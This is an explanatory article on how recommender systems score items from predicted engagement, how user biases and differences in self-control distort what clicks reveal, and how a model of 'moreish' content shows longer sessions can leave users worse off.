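# Recommender systems, user biases and user welfare

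## What does a recommender system take its users to want?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders order the posts in a social media feed, select the next video or song, and fill the front pages of shops, news sites and streaming services. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually doesn't need a query, so it has already chosen what comes first when someone opens the app. The technique goes back to the collaborative filtering programs of the 1990s, which predicted a person's tastes from those of people who had liked the same things. Most systems still use patterns across users.

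A recommender system needs some estimate of what each user wants. Large systems get this mostly by recording what people click, play, share and buy, and predicting more of the same. But people also click on things they would rather not have clicked on, and a system that learns from those clicks can serve them badly even when nobody at the company means them any harm.

### How one recommendation comes about

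Recommender systems have much the same design across companies. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified version, drawing on co-authors at Meta, Google and Spotify. Moderators and automatic filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, coarse search called candidate generation then narrows the pool, which may hold billions of items, to the few hundred or few thousand that might suit the user at that moment. A ranking model scores these candidates, and the system keeps those with the highest scores. Many systems then re-rank the remaining items by comparing them with one another, so that the feed doesn't show many versions of the same story.

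Most of the personalisation happens in the scoring. The model does not estimate how good an item is. It estimates, for each of several actions, the probability that this user will take that action on seeing the item. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + w₃ × P(action 3) + …

The probabilities come from a model trained on records of what users did with earlier items. A product team picks the weights, tests them on some of the users and adjusts them.

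Suppose Nina opens a news app on her lunch break, and the recommender has narrowed its choice to two articles, a report on a celebrity's paternity scandal and a guide to personal finance. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Scandal | Finance guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Comment | 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Save for later | 4 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| **Score** | | **0.64** | **0.49** |
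| **Score if a save weighs 8** | | **0.68** | **0.81** |

With the original weights, the scandal ranks first. If the team doubles the weight on saving, the finance guide ranks first instead; the order flips once that weight passes about 6.1. Nina and the model's predictions about her are the same in both cases. Her front page changes only because the company changed how much a save counts.

Code published by X, formerly Twitter, shows the same structure at full scale. According to X, its feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and a worldwide pool of other posts, and ranks both with one model that predicts engagement probabilities. In August 2026 the company also released the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that release, reports a few thousand candidate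 posts per request and about sixty predictions for each. The system keeps fifty posts after scoring and shows 35. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. After summing the weighted predictions, the system reduces the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its value and cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a quarter.

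X's formula multiplies each action's weight by the estimated probability that a particular viewer will take that action. It doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, so some users were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model estimates that Nina has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the report subtracts 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel. Comments in X's code explain that rare actions need large weights to have any effect. A weight therefore reflects both how much the company cares about an action and how rarely people take it, and an outsider cannot infer the company's values from the weights alone.

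Nor do the numbers stay put. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted of Twitter's 2023 formula that platforms change their weights often, and Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's log of the 2026 releases, has the weight on "not interested" going from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. (Commenters on Slashdot also pointed out that nobody outside the company can check whether the live site runs the published code.)

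### Why clicks stand in for wants

The actions in such a formula are generally called engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that is thought to correlate with value, whether to the user, the platform or someone else. Nina's click records only that she tapped on the scandal story. Someone who counts it in the story's favour is assuming that it is some evidence of what she wants.

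Economists call a preference inferred in this way a revealed preference. If a person takes A when B was equally available, the reasoning goes, she prefers A to B. Nina tapped the scandal with the finance guide just below it, so she prefers the scandal. A recommender built to benefit her needs one more step, from what she prefers to what is good for her. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, find both steps packed into the story that researchers usually tell about recommenders, in which the system estimates preferences and uses them to find good items for people. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and that it leans on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since overtaken. (Whether satisfied preferences are what makes a life go well is a dispute of its own.)

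Engineers need not believe any of this literally. Many ranking formulas include signals unrelated to engagement, such as a source's credibility, and some behaviour, such as tapping "not interested", is meant to correct the feed. In practice the assumption is a default, so when a system has no other evidence about Nina and the scandal story, it counts her click in the story's favour.

There are solid practical reasons for the default. Nina produces many signals in one lunch break without any effort. Surveys reach a very small share of users and can't be sent to the same person too often, while paid raters cost money and disagree with one another. Stray and colleagues put the advantage of behavioural data at many orders of magnitude. Edelman, a critic of revealed preference, grants in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021) that it is hard to displace because it is simple, robust, fine-grained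 and applicable everywhere, and thinks any rival source of information would have to match it on those counts. Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of 715 X users, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms use engagement as their main gauge of interest because it is easy to measure. His co-author Michael Bernstein adds that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a desire for more.

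Companies also survey a few users, train a model to predict the answers from behaviour, and rank items for everybody by the predicted answers. YouTube has used satisfaction surveys in this way, and Facebook has asked people whether individual posts were worth their time. Stray and colleagues consider the method promising but warn that predicted answers can drift away from what people would have said.

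### Four things "what Nina wants" can mean

A person may click on celebrity gossip most days but wish she read about personal finance. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with news articles that used two recommenders. One was built to predict what people were actually drawn to, and the other to predict what they would ideally want to read. The recommender built on ideals was more likely to pick personal finance tips than a paternity scandal, and the other was more likely to pick the scandal.

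Her revealed preference is for gossip, since that is what she clicks on.

Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. If the app shows her the question "What would you like more of?" and she types "money advice", that is a stated preference, even if she thought about it for only two seconds. She may be sincere, or she may have typed what sounds respectable, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. The wording and context of the question also affect answers.

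Nina's ideal preference is the one she wishes she had. She would like to be someone who reaches for the finance guide, and it irritates her that she isn't. Khambatta and colleagues asked their participants about ideal preferences directly: "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They also asked a matching question about what people actually wanted, so the experiment measured both ideal and "actual" preferences through what people said.

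Nina's reflective preference is what she would want after informed and unhurried thought, and it can differ from her ideal. Suppose she spends a weekend going through her accounts. She may find that she needs only one good article about pensions, and that she has no reason to give up ten minutes of gossip a day, which she enjoys and passes on to her sister. In that case, her ideal came partly from other people's ideas of what sensible people read. Or she may find that she has been losing money for years through inattention and wants the guide more than ever. Nobody can record a reflective preference directly. What she says is evidence of it, especially when she has had time and information, and what she does may also be evidence.

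A recommender system trained on clicks may learn that users click on gossip, but little else about what they want. *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* (Morewedge, 2024) argues that when a system infers preferences from clicks, views and purchases, the biases behind those actions become part of the algorithm.

### Recommenders as an alignment problem

The complaint is older than the current argument about social media. In 2016 the recommender researchers Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen published "Behaviorism Is Not Enough". The title refers to the school of psychology that studied only observable behaviour, and they argued that recommender research had the same limitation because it used behaviour both to build its systems and to judge them. They wanted designers to listen to what users say as well, and imagined recommenders that help people live the life they wish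 to lead.

Three years later Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon proposed the alignment of recommender systems as a cause in its own right for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful places to put money and careers. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue what the people it serves want, or what is good for them, rather than a flawed proxy. In a 2022 synthesis with 21 authors, Stray, Ekstrand and colleagues widened the aim to human values in general. They collected values from earlier lists and consulted about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. They offered no general theory, but they did ask what a feed should optimise for if not engagement, a question that critics of engagement tend to skip.

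Progress has been uneven. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue in *We’re Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that the field has built increasingly sophisticated work on broken foundations and needs to rethink whom it serves. In September 2026, Stray and Renée DiResta released a feed for the network Bluesky that lets people see how it ranks posts for them and change that ranking (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*).

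Recommender systems appeal to alignment researchers as a real example, since they already choose for billions of people by maximising a number that somebody wrote down. That number is a proxy, and a proxy tends to become a worse measure of what it stands for once people act on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Schools judged by test scores, for example, start teaching to the test. X gives posts credit for the replies it predicts they will get, so people write posts that fish for replies. By December 2026, X's code contained labels meant to remove that credit from such posts, though Mick could not confirm that the last switch for doing so was on.

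An engineer on Netflix's recommender, replying to the case for alignment work, said they did not know what "aligned" meant here. The engineer argued that the system was already aligned in the basic sense that anyone would prefer its suggestions to random ones, and that without a way to measure anything more, nobody could tell whether they were making progress. Another participant answered that random suggestions were the wrong comparison. This person had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the person wanted, and proposed instead that a user should at least be better off because the system exists.

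The engineer was right about random suggestions, at least for news. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, both personalised recommenders beat a random choice of article on every measure. The experiment also compared the two personalised recommenders with each other, by recording what readers chose and asking whether they felt better off, so a rough measure does exist. The objection holds against anyone who uses "aligned" as praise without offering a test. It does not show that the word is meaningless, because one feed can serve Nina worse than another whether or not the company can detect it.

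The engineer also proposed subscriptions as a test of what users want. Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so if people pay for what they want, the company has every reason to provide it. This is revealed preference again, applied to payments instead of clicks. Payments are probably better evidence, since people have longer to think about them, but they come late and reflect everything the service does. Day to day, a company sees finer-grained behaviour. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that when Netflix tested improved recommendations on 8.5 million users, people watched more and relied more on what the system suggested. This could be because the suggestions had become more useful to them or because they had become harder to resist.

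The engineer added that asking people instead is also difficult, because few subscribers rate anything and most ignore the controls they have. Suppose Netflix served the uplifting documentaries people say they want, and more of them cancelled. Would that mean they truly preferred to have no Netflix? Some might have discovered that they never cared for documentaries. Others might want them as much as they said, but still go wherever the crime shows are at ten in the evening. Netflix couldn't tell these two groups apart from their cancellations.

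## Which biases and personal differences distort what behaviour reveals?

Netflix could not tell its two kinds of cancellers apart because its records show what people did but not how they came to do it. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways this missing information causes algorithms to err. People choose quickly, from habit or because of the setting; they choose what they want at that moment over what they think they should choose; and they choose from what is already popular, since that is mostly what they see. Non-profit organisations and governments also build algorithms with this fault.

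### Quick choices and habits

People short of time, knowledge or energy rely on intuition, habit and whatever the setting makes easy. This usually works well enough, but it means the same person can behave in opposite ways in two settings. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of retirement saving. People may save more when the money comes out of future pay rises than when it comes out of current pay. An algorithm trained only on the first scheme would then infer that people like to save, while one trained only on the second would infer that they don't. Unless the data cover both schemes, the algorithm can't distinguish people's preferences from the effect of the scheme. Habits cause a similar problem. Most smokers want to quit, but their shopping records suggest a steady liking for cigarettes.

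Rational users also make misleading clicks, because people often click to find out whether they want something. A formula that gives credit for every click does so even when the user turns out not to be interested. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed members of a large Chinese community for software developers. Of 5,556 respondents, 94% had at some time hesitated over a recommendation, and 90% agreed that clicking on a product and then doing nothing more implies no real interest in it. In a second survey, 59% said they felt frustrated, or that they had wasted their time, when something they had looked at for a while turned out not to interest them. These figures are probably too high, because the questions described the situation and asked for a yes or a no.

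### Prejudice learned from snap decisions

Haste can also change which item a person picks. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by studying prejudice, because snap judgments tend to favour people's own group more than considered ones do. They use the common labels System 1 for fast, impulsive decision-making and System 2 for the slow, deliberate kind. For convenience they call the System 2 choice the preference, but they grant that nobody can be certain what a person truly prefers.

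Their model of a click is short:

P(click) = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ), where v = u × (1 − b × g)

Here u is the value of the post to the user, g is 1 if its author belongs to another group and 0 if not, and b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when the user is choosing fast. When u = 1, she clicks on a post from her own group 73% of the time. She clicks on an outsider's post 69% of the time when b is 0.2 and 62% when b is 0.5. The post is worth the same to her in every case, but a system that ranks by clicks will place outsiders' posts lower, and lower still if its data come from fast scrolling.

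In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a set of 42. Each film was recommended by a stranger whose name signalled race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so they carried no information about the films. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while the others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty of time. Unhurried participants chose films recommended by their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than other films. Hurried participants chose films recommended by outsiders about 18% of the time and films recommended by their own group 3.1 points more often. The researchers then trained one recommender on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same set of other participants. On average, the recommender trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended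 by a participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

A repeat with 753 white men is harder to interpret. Their choices showed no detectable favouritism, hurried or not, and the estimate was slightly smaller for the hurried men. Yet recommenders trained on the hurried choices favoured the men's own group by 3.3 places, and those trained on the unhurried choices by 1.9. Agan and colleagues attribute this to averaging. One person's choice of film depends on many things that no model records. Predictions average these out and keep only the differences tied to recorded features, so a gap too small to detect in the choices can still determine the order of otherwise similar films. This is a real and worrying property of ranking, but the hurried men were no more biased than the unhurried ones, so the experiment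 adds little to the case against haste.

The researchers also audited Facebook. They compared News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. A survey of 300 users confirmed that people put more thought into adding a friend than into reacting to a post. For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post in the first 60 items of their feed. News Feed placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by other friends. For the 436 users who also went through their friend suggestions, the researchers found no such gap in the suggestions and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. In an audit of 200 users in India, which looked at religion instead of race, the gap was 1.11 places in News Feed. The researchers detected none in friend suggestions,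 but with the smaller sample they could rule out only a gap larger than 0.84 places.

The users' ratings barely favoured their own group. For American users, friends from their own group accounted for 44.7% of the ten posts the users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on.

News Feed and People You May Know differ in many ways besides the speed of the behaviour behind them, and the researchers could not inspect the workings of either. They also asked about friend suggestions differently, having users rate how familiar each person was, which is not the same as wanting the suggestion. The audits alone therefore do not show that haste is the cause, but together with the first film experiment they make it a good candidate.

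### The documentary that stayed on the shelf

Even without time pressure, a person may choose differently for tonight than for next week. Behavioural economists call this present bias, and model it either as a steep discount on anything later than now or as a conflict between a short-sighted self and a far-sighted one. Researchers call options that pay off at once "wants" and options that pay off later "shoulds". Recommenders mostly record what people choose at the moment of consumption, when they are most likely to choose wants.

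DVD rental by post made both kinds of choice visible. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied 4,474 customers of the Australian company Quickflix over four months of 2006. Each customer kept an ordered list of films to rent, held three discs at a time with no late fees, and received the next film on the list after posting one back. Customers were choosing for the future when they added a film to the list, and for that evening when they picked a disc to watch. The researchers used volunteers' ratings of 500 films to estimate where each film in the catalogue fell on a scale from want to should. *Alien vs. Predator* scored near the want end and *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, at the should end.

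Customers kept the shoulds slightly longer. The estimated difference between those two films is 17%, or about a day and a half. When customers rented two films in a row, they returned the second before the first 13.3% of the time if the first was more of a should, and 11.3% of the time if it was more of a want.

Present bias probably explains most of these delays, though a sizeable minority of customers may have been reasonably waiting until they felt like watching a documentary. Milkman and colleagues found that the same customers delayed less as they gained experience, and argue that they would have had no reason to change if the delay had served them. They also asked 121 people who had returned films out of order why they had done so. About 65% said the other film was more appealing when the time came, and 31% said they had been saving the "should" film for the right mood.

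This study looked at customers renting discs from Quickflix and did not examine recommendations. It therefore can't fully support the claim for which Morewedge and colleagues cite it, that Netflix users fill their lists with highbrow films but end up streaming the lowbrow ones its algorithm recommends. It does show that a company can hold two conflicting records of the same customer's behaviour. Her list reflects what she planned to watch, while her return dates reflect what she got round to watching. Both are revealed preferences, so a company that trains only on viewing has chosen one over the other, even if nobody there considered the choice.

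### Popular because visible

A recommender needs many observations of an item before it can predict who will like it. New and obscure items have few, so the system seldom recommends them and they gather few more. Morewedge and colleagues remark that, without considerable engineering, a system would recommend Harry Potter everywhere, even to readers of *Mastering the Art of French Cooking*. The company people keep also affects their behaviour. For example, someone may follow the sports news mainly because her friends talk about sport.

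*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) recounts the classic demonstration, an experiment called MusicLab. Participants evaluated songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. A few songs got most of the downloads, but the winning songs varied widely between identical copies of the site. A song's quality, as measured in a control condition, predicted its success poorly.

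Those listeners may have been following the crowd, or they may have started at the top of the list. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations. The researchers showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts, ten at a time, and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read. They rotated the order so that each post appeared at every rank across participants, and hid the counts of upvotes and comments from some participants. Moving a post from the lower half to first place raised its odds of selection by about two thirds, while a participant's declared interest in the topic raised them by only 40%.

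Only 27 of the 585 people named position as an influence. Rank changed which posts people picked, but it had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they judged a post to be. The counts of upvotes and comments had no detectable effect either, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one, and every post on that feed was already popular. Choosing from a screenshot also differs somewhat from using Reddit.

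A click on the top item partly reflects the recommender's own ranking. Engineers can correct for this by giving more weight to clicks further down the page, if they know how strongly rank affects the person clicking.

### Are some biases worth keeping?

In *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem*, Schedl, Lesota and colleagues (2024) object to treating bias only as a distortion, as this section has so far. They say psychologists have begun to recognise the good that some biases do, for example by making learning and decisions more efficient. They want designers to look for biases without assuming they are harmful, and to use the helpful ones. They offer three small experiments as a start.

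The first concerns the feature-positive effect, people's tendency to notice what is present more readily than what is missing. The researchers took a model that matches applicants to job advertisements and removed adjectives from the advertisements. The more they removed, the more good matches the model missed. When they inserted adjectives typical of advertisements on which the model did well, it correctly identified 12.9% of the matches it had previously missed. No applicants or employers took part, so the finding is about the model's sensitivity to wording. A model that treats "a passionate dentist" differently from "a dentist" seems to need fixing.

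The Ikea effect is the extra value people place on things they helped to make. One test of it covered 88 people who both made and played playlists. Of these, 48 played their own more often than other people's, and 18 did the reverse. But people fill their own playlists with songs they already like, so they would play them more even if the effort of making them had added nothing.

The third experiment used listening records from 11,776 people to study cultural homophily, here meaning a tendency to favour music from one's own country. Finnish artists made 2.3% of the songs in the sample but received 17% of Finnish listeners' plays. Language, local concerts and taste could all explain this difference. It is a bias only in the sense that it differs from choosing songs at random, which nobody wants to do.

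None of the three measured whether anyone was better off, so they did not test the claim that biases can help users. The claim is still reasonable, because starting at the top of a list is a good habit if whoever ordered the list did it well. A shortcut harms someone when it leads her to something she would not endorse on reflection, and psychologists' calling it a bias does not show that it did.

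### The same click from different people

Users have different weaknesses, which the argument so far has left out. A click on the scandal story in Nina's news app can conceal at least four kinds of difference between users.

Omar clicks on celebrity gossip because he enjoys it, while his colleague finds it dull and doesn't click. Recommenders are meant to find such differences in taste, which have large effects on what people choose. In the Reddit experiment, the odds that people would pick a post roughly doubled if it came from a community they had said they visit.

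Beth enjoys gossip as much as Omar does, but she thinks newspapers should leave people's families alone and would rather not reward the ones that don't. She and Omar differ in their values, meaning what they consider worth doing or supporting, regardless of what they enjoy.

Luis also likes gossip and shares Beth's objection to it. He scrolls past the story and she taps on it, so they differ in self-control. A system that records only taps will treat Beth as the same kind of user as Omar.

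People also differ in how strongly a particular bias affects them. Priya opens whatever is at the top of a list, while her brother reads the whole list first. This difference is separate from self-control, because even a disciplined person can be open to an influence she hasn't noticed, as nearly everyone in the Reddit experiment seems to have been.

Evidence on how much people differ in self-control is thin. Milkman and colleagues ran their analysis separately for each of 3,915 Quickflix customers and found that 55% held "should" films longer than "want" films, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. Each estimate rests on only about 26 rentals, so some customers will have landed on the wrong side by luck, and some of the other 45% may also have present bias. The average tendency is real, but these records can't reliably distinguish customers with more self-control from those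 with less.

The same person's behaviour also varies with circumstances and over time. Someone may care about the economy and the climate but only have the energy for entertainment news after work. In the film experiment by Agan and colleagues, participants were randomly assigned to hurry, so the extra favouritism came from hurrying rather than from the kind of person. The Quickflix customers changed within months. A single permanent score for each user's impulsiveness would miss this variation.

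Some occasions also produce more data than others. Lerman argues in a position paper that fast reactions are more frequent than considered ones and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict, and that people rely on them more when they have too much information. If so, a model trained to predict behaviour will be most accurate when people are least reflective. The paper's claim is argued rather than measured, but it fits how feeds work, since an hour of scrolling produces far more records than a decision to read one long article.

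### One rule for everybody

Researchers who can't experiment on a real platform often simulate one with artificial users, who usually all follow the same rule for choosing among recommendations. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) tested how using a single rule affects the results. They simulated two years of recommendations for 2,461 real users of a film-rating site, retraining the recommender after each monthly round. They tried 14 rules, such as always taking the top two suggestions, taking the most popular ones, or choosing with a probability that falls with rank. They then compared each simulated user's mix of genres with that of the films the real person went on to rate.

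The rule that fit users' choices best on average made the probability of choosing a suggestion fall steeply with its rank. It was the best fit for at most 25.8% of users under any of the five recommendation methods tested. Under one common method, always choosing the most popular suggestions was the worst-fitting rule for 22.8% of users but the best for 5.1%. A simulation that gives everyone the same rule can therefore look accurate on average while misdescribing particular people, including any whom the recommender harms.

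It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Several of the 14 rules were nearly identical, which divides similar users among them. When Ungruh and colleagues gave each user the rule that had fitted that person best in hindsight, the gain was small. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match of genres, the score rose from 0.873 to 0.878 with one recommendation method, by less with others, and not at all with random recommendations. No rule predicted the actual titles well. The study shows that people differ in how they pick from a list, but the rules leave out values and self-control, so it provides no evidence about those.

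### Other people's habits

Real recommenders adapt to each user, but where they lack data on her, they use the behaviour of similar people. Suppose Nina's news app has similar data on 100 readers. Forty of them can't resist gossip and click on it half the time, while the other sixty click on it a tenth of the time. All of them click on finance guides a fifth of the time. The group's average for gossip is 26%, so the app shows gossip first to a new reader who resembles the group. But she is probably one of the sixty, who are twice as likely to click on a finance guide as on gossip.

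Her own clicks will gradually correct the estimate, but she makes them on a page that the system arranged around the habits of the other forty, with the scandal in the most prominent spot. Agan and colleagues make the same point about prejudice. Because the model pools data across users, some users' bias against outsiders can lower outsiders' posts in the feeds of people who don't share it.

One case in the music experiment may be harmless. Australian listeners gave 7.7% of their plays to Australian artists, but when Schedl and colleagues trained a recommender on the data, only 1.7% of its suggestions to Australians were by Australian artists. For Canadians, the equivalent figures were 8.3% and 3.0%. German and Finnish listeners were recommended about as much domestic music as they played. A plausible reason is that Australians and Canadians otherwise listen to much the same music as Americans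 and Britons, so the model's suggestions followed the larger groups' habits even where Australians and Canadians differed from them.

Pooling users' data could also spread good habits. Morewedge and colleagues suggest training algorithms on people who decide well or are in a state that others would like to be in, such as safer drivers or happier users. This seems reasonable for driving, since nearly everyone wants to avoid injury. For reading, it assumes that happier users have better habits and not just different tastes. A happy user who reads pension guides, for example, may just be interested in pensions, and it is hard to tell habits from tastes in behavioural data.

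## How can a longer session leave a user worse off?

The biases described so far mostly affect which item a user picks, but how long she stays can be just as misleading. Platforms often treat a long session as a sign that the user liked what she saw, and often she did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who notices that a guest sitting beside a bowl of potato chips has quickly eaten nearly all of them. He wants her to be happy, so he refills the bowl. She may love chips, or she may have been hoping someone would move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from how much she ate. If the bowl had held salad, she would probably have been glad of more.

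Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of someone using a feed. They assume that the platform wants only to benefit its users but can observe nothing except how long users stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from pursuing advertising money. A volunteer who wrote a browser extension to re-rank the feed would make the same mistake with the same data.

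### The two phases of a session

Suppose Nina is watching short videos, one after another. In the model, System 1 reacts to the video in front of her and System 2 thinks ahead. Four numbers describe her session:

- v is the average value of a video to System 2, as long as she still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever she would do with the same time elsewhere, her outside option.
- q is the chance, after each video, that System 2 still wants more.
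- p is the chance, after each video, that System 1 carries on to the next one regardless of what System 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

In the first phase of the session, Nina still wants to watch. She sees one video, then a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each of these videos gives her v, and she gives up W to watch it, so she gains v − W on average. Whether System 1 is also active makes no difference, because either system would lead her to continue.

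In the second phase, Nina's System 2 is satisfied and she wants to leave, but she can do so only when a video fails to hook System 1. If the last video she wanted doesn't hook her, she leaves without entering this phase. She watches a first unwanted video with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, for an expected total of p/(1 − p). System 2 gets nothing from these videos, and she loses W on each.

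Adding the phases together gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first formula can also be written as v/(1 − q) minus W times the expected length. Nina's benefit is therefore the total value of the videos she wanted minus the value of the time she spent. Raising p only lengthens the session, whereas raising q also increases the total value of those videos.

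System 2 also decides whether to open the app. The user knows roughly what a visit will be worth, including the part that System 1 will control, and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

### Ten videos, two outcomes

Let W = 1 and v = 2, so that a wanted video is worth twice as much as the same time spent elsewhere.

| q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Utility |
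|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the first four rows, the company makes its videos steadily more moreish. Sessions double in length while Nina's benefit falls to nothing. If p goes any higher, she stops visiting and session length drops from 10 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and remark that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. They prove that when only p varies, engagement is always highest at the value of p where the user gains nothing.

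The last row also has a session of ten videos, but here Nina wanted all ten. A company that looks only at session length can't distinguish this feed from the one in the row above. If it tested each against the original feed, sessions would be twice as long in both tests.

The lowest possible p is not always best for the user, because people often enjoy the things that hook them. Suppose that each video's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.8 and W at 1. Nina's utility now rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 near p = 0.55, where she watches 6.2 videos. After that, the unwanted time lowers her utility by more than the better videos raise it. By p = 0.8 her utility is back to 5, though her sessions have grown to 9 videos. Engagement peaks near p = 0.905, with sessions of 14.5 videos and a utility of zero. A company that kept raising p to increase engagement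 would help her at first and then harm her, while her sessions grew longer throughout.

### Two users on one platform

Moreishness also depends on the person. Kleinberg and colleagues note that some party guests can't leave nuts alone, while others have no trouble with them. To see how this affects a platform's data, suppose Luis and Beth use the same video app but differ in self-control. For both, v = 2, q = 0.8 and W = 1, but p is 0.5 for Luis and 0.8 for Beth.

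Luis watches 6 videos per session and gains 4 units of benefit, while Beth watches 9 and gains 1. Beth accounts for 60% of their combined views but only a fifth of their combined benefit. A recommender that learns equally from every view therefore learns mostly from Beth, and because she didn't want four of the nine videos she watched, much of what it learns from her is wrong.

Suppose the company tests a feed that is slightly harder to stop watching, which raises p to 0.55 for Luis and 0.82 for Beth. Total viewing rises from 15 videos to about 15.8, so the company adopts the change, although both users are now worse off. The next change raises p to 0.6 and 0.85. Luis's sessions lengthen again, to 6.5 videos, and his benefit falls to 3.5. A visit would now do Beth more harm than good, so she leaves, even though she had seemed the keenest user and the previous change had made her sessions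 longer.

On a real platform with millions of users, people would reach this point at different times, so the company would lose them gradually. It might not connect the loss with changes that had done well in its tests.

### What else the company could measure

Because session length is ambiguous, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. In the model, the difference is p/(1 − p), so companies can calculate p directly from it.

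Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, collected data of this kind from 21 people over a week, with surveys on 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between the time people had intended to spend and the time they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. When the researchers analysed both together, the estimated effect of length halved. Regret was also higher at night and after people had been using productivity apps, when their time was presumably worth more to them elsewhere. These results fit the model well, but most participants were undergraduates, and the same person reported both the gap and the regret, so someone who regretted a session may have remembered planning a shorter one.

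The order in which people do things within a session also offers some evidence of a second phase, though more for Instagram than for TikTok. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) used 34,000 smartphone screenshots to reconstruct what people did in each session. Instagram sessions tended to begin with messages and posts from accounts the person followed, which people seldom regretted, and then drift towards less valuable activities. On TikTok, recommended videos, which people regretted watching more than anything else, made up a high proportion of what users watched from the moment they opened the app.

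Even so, a company shouldn't simply minimise unwanted time, because it could eliminate all of it by driving everyone away. In the example where value rises with p, Nina is best off with a feed on which she watches about 1.2 unwanted videos per session.

Companies could also ask how satisfied people were with each session and compare the answers with session length. If p is greater than q, System 1 keeps users watching after System 2 has lost interest. Long sessions then consist largely of unwanted videos, and beyond some length satisfaction falls as sessions get longer. If q is greater than p, satisfaction eventually rises with length. Even if satisfaction doesn't change with length, users may still be watching many videos they don't want. Beth's original feed had p = q = 0.8 and v = 2W, so her expected benefit is 1 whether she watches two videos or twenty. A survey would show no link between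 length and satisfaction, although nearly half her viewing was unwanted.

#### Who still comes, and how soon

Counting active users can reveal harm that session length does not show. Suppose the value of people's time elsewhere is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, with v = 2 and q = 0.8 for everyone. At p = 0.5, everyone visits and watches 6 videos on average. At p = 0.8, the average visitor watches 9, but the people with the best alternatives stop visiting. Only 61% of people remain, so total viewing falls to 5.5 videos per person, including those who left. Counting active users would still miss the harm from a rise in p from 0.5 to 0.6, which lengthens the average session to 6.5 videos and makes everyone worse off without driving anyone away.

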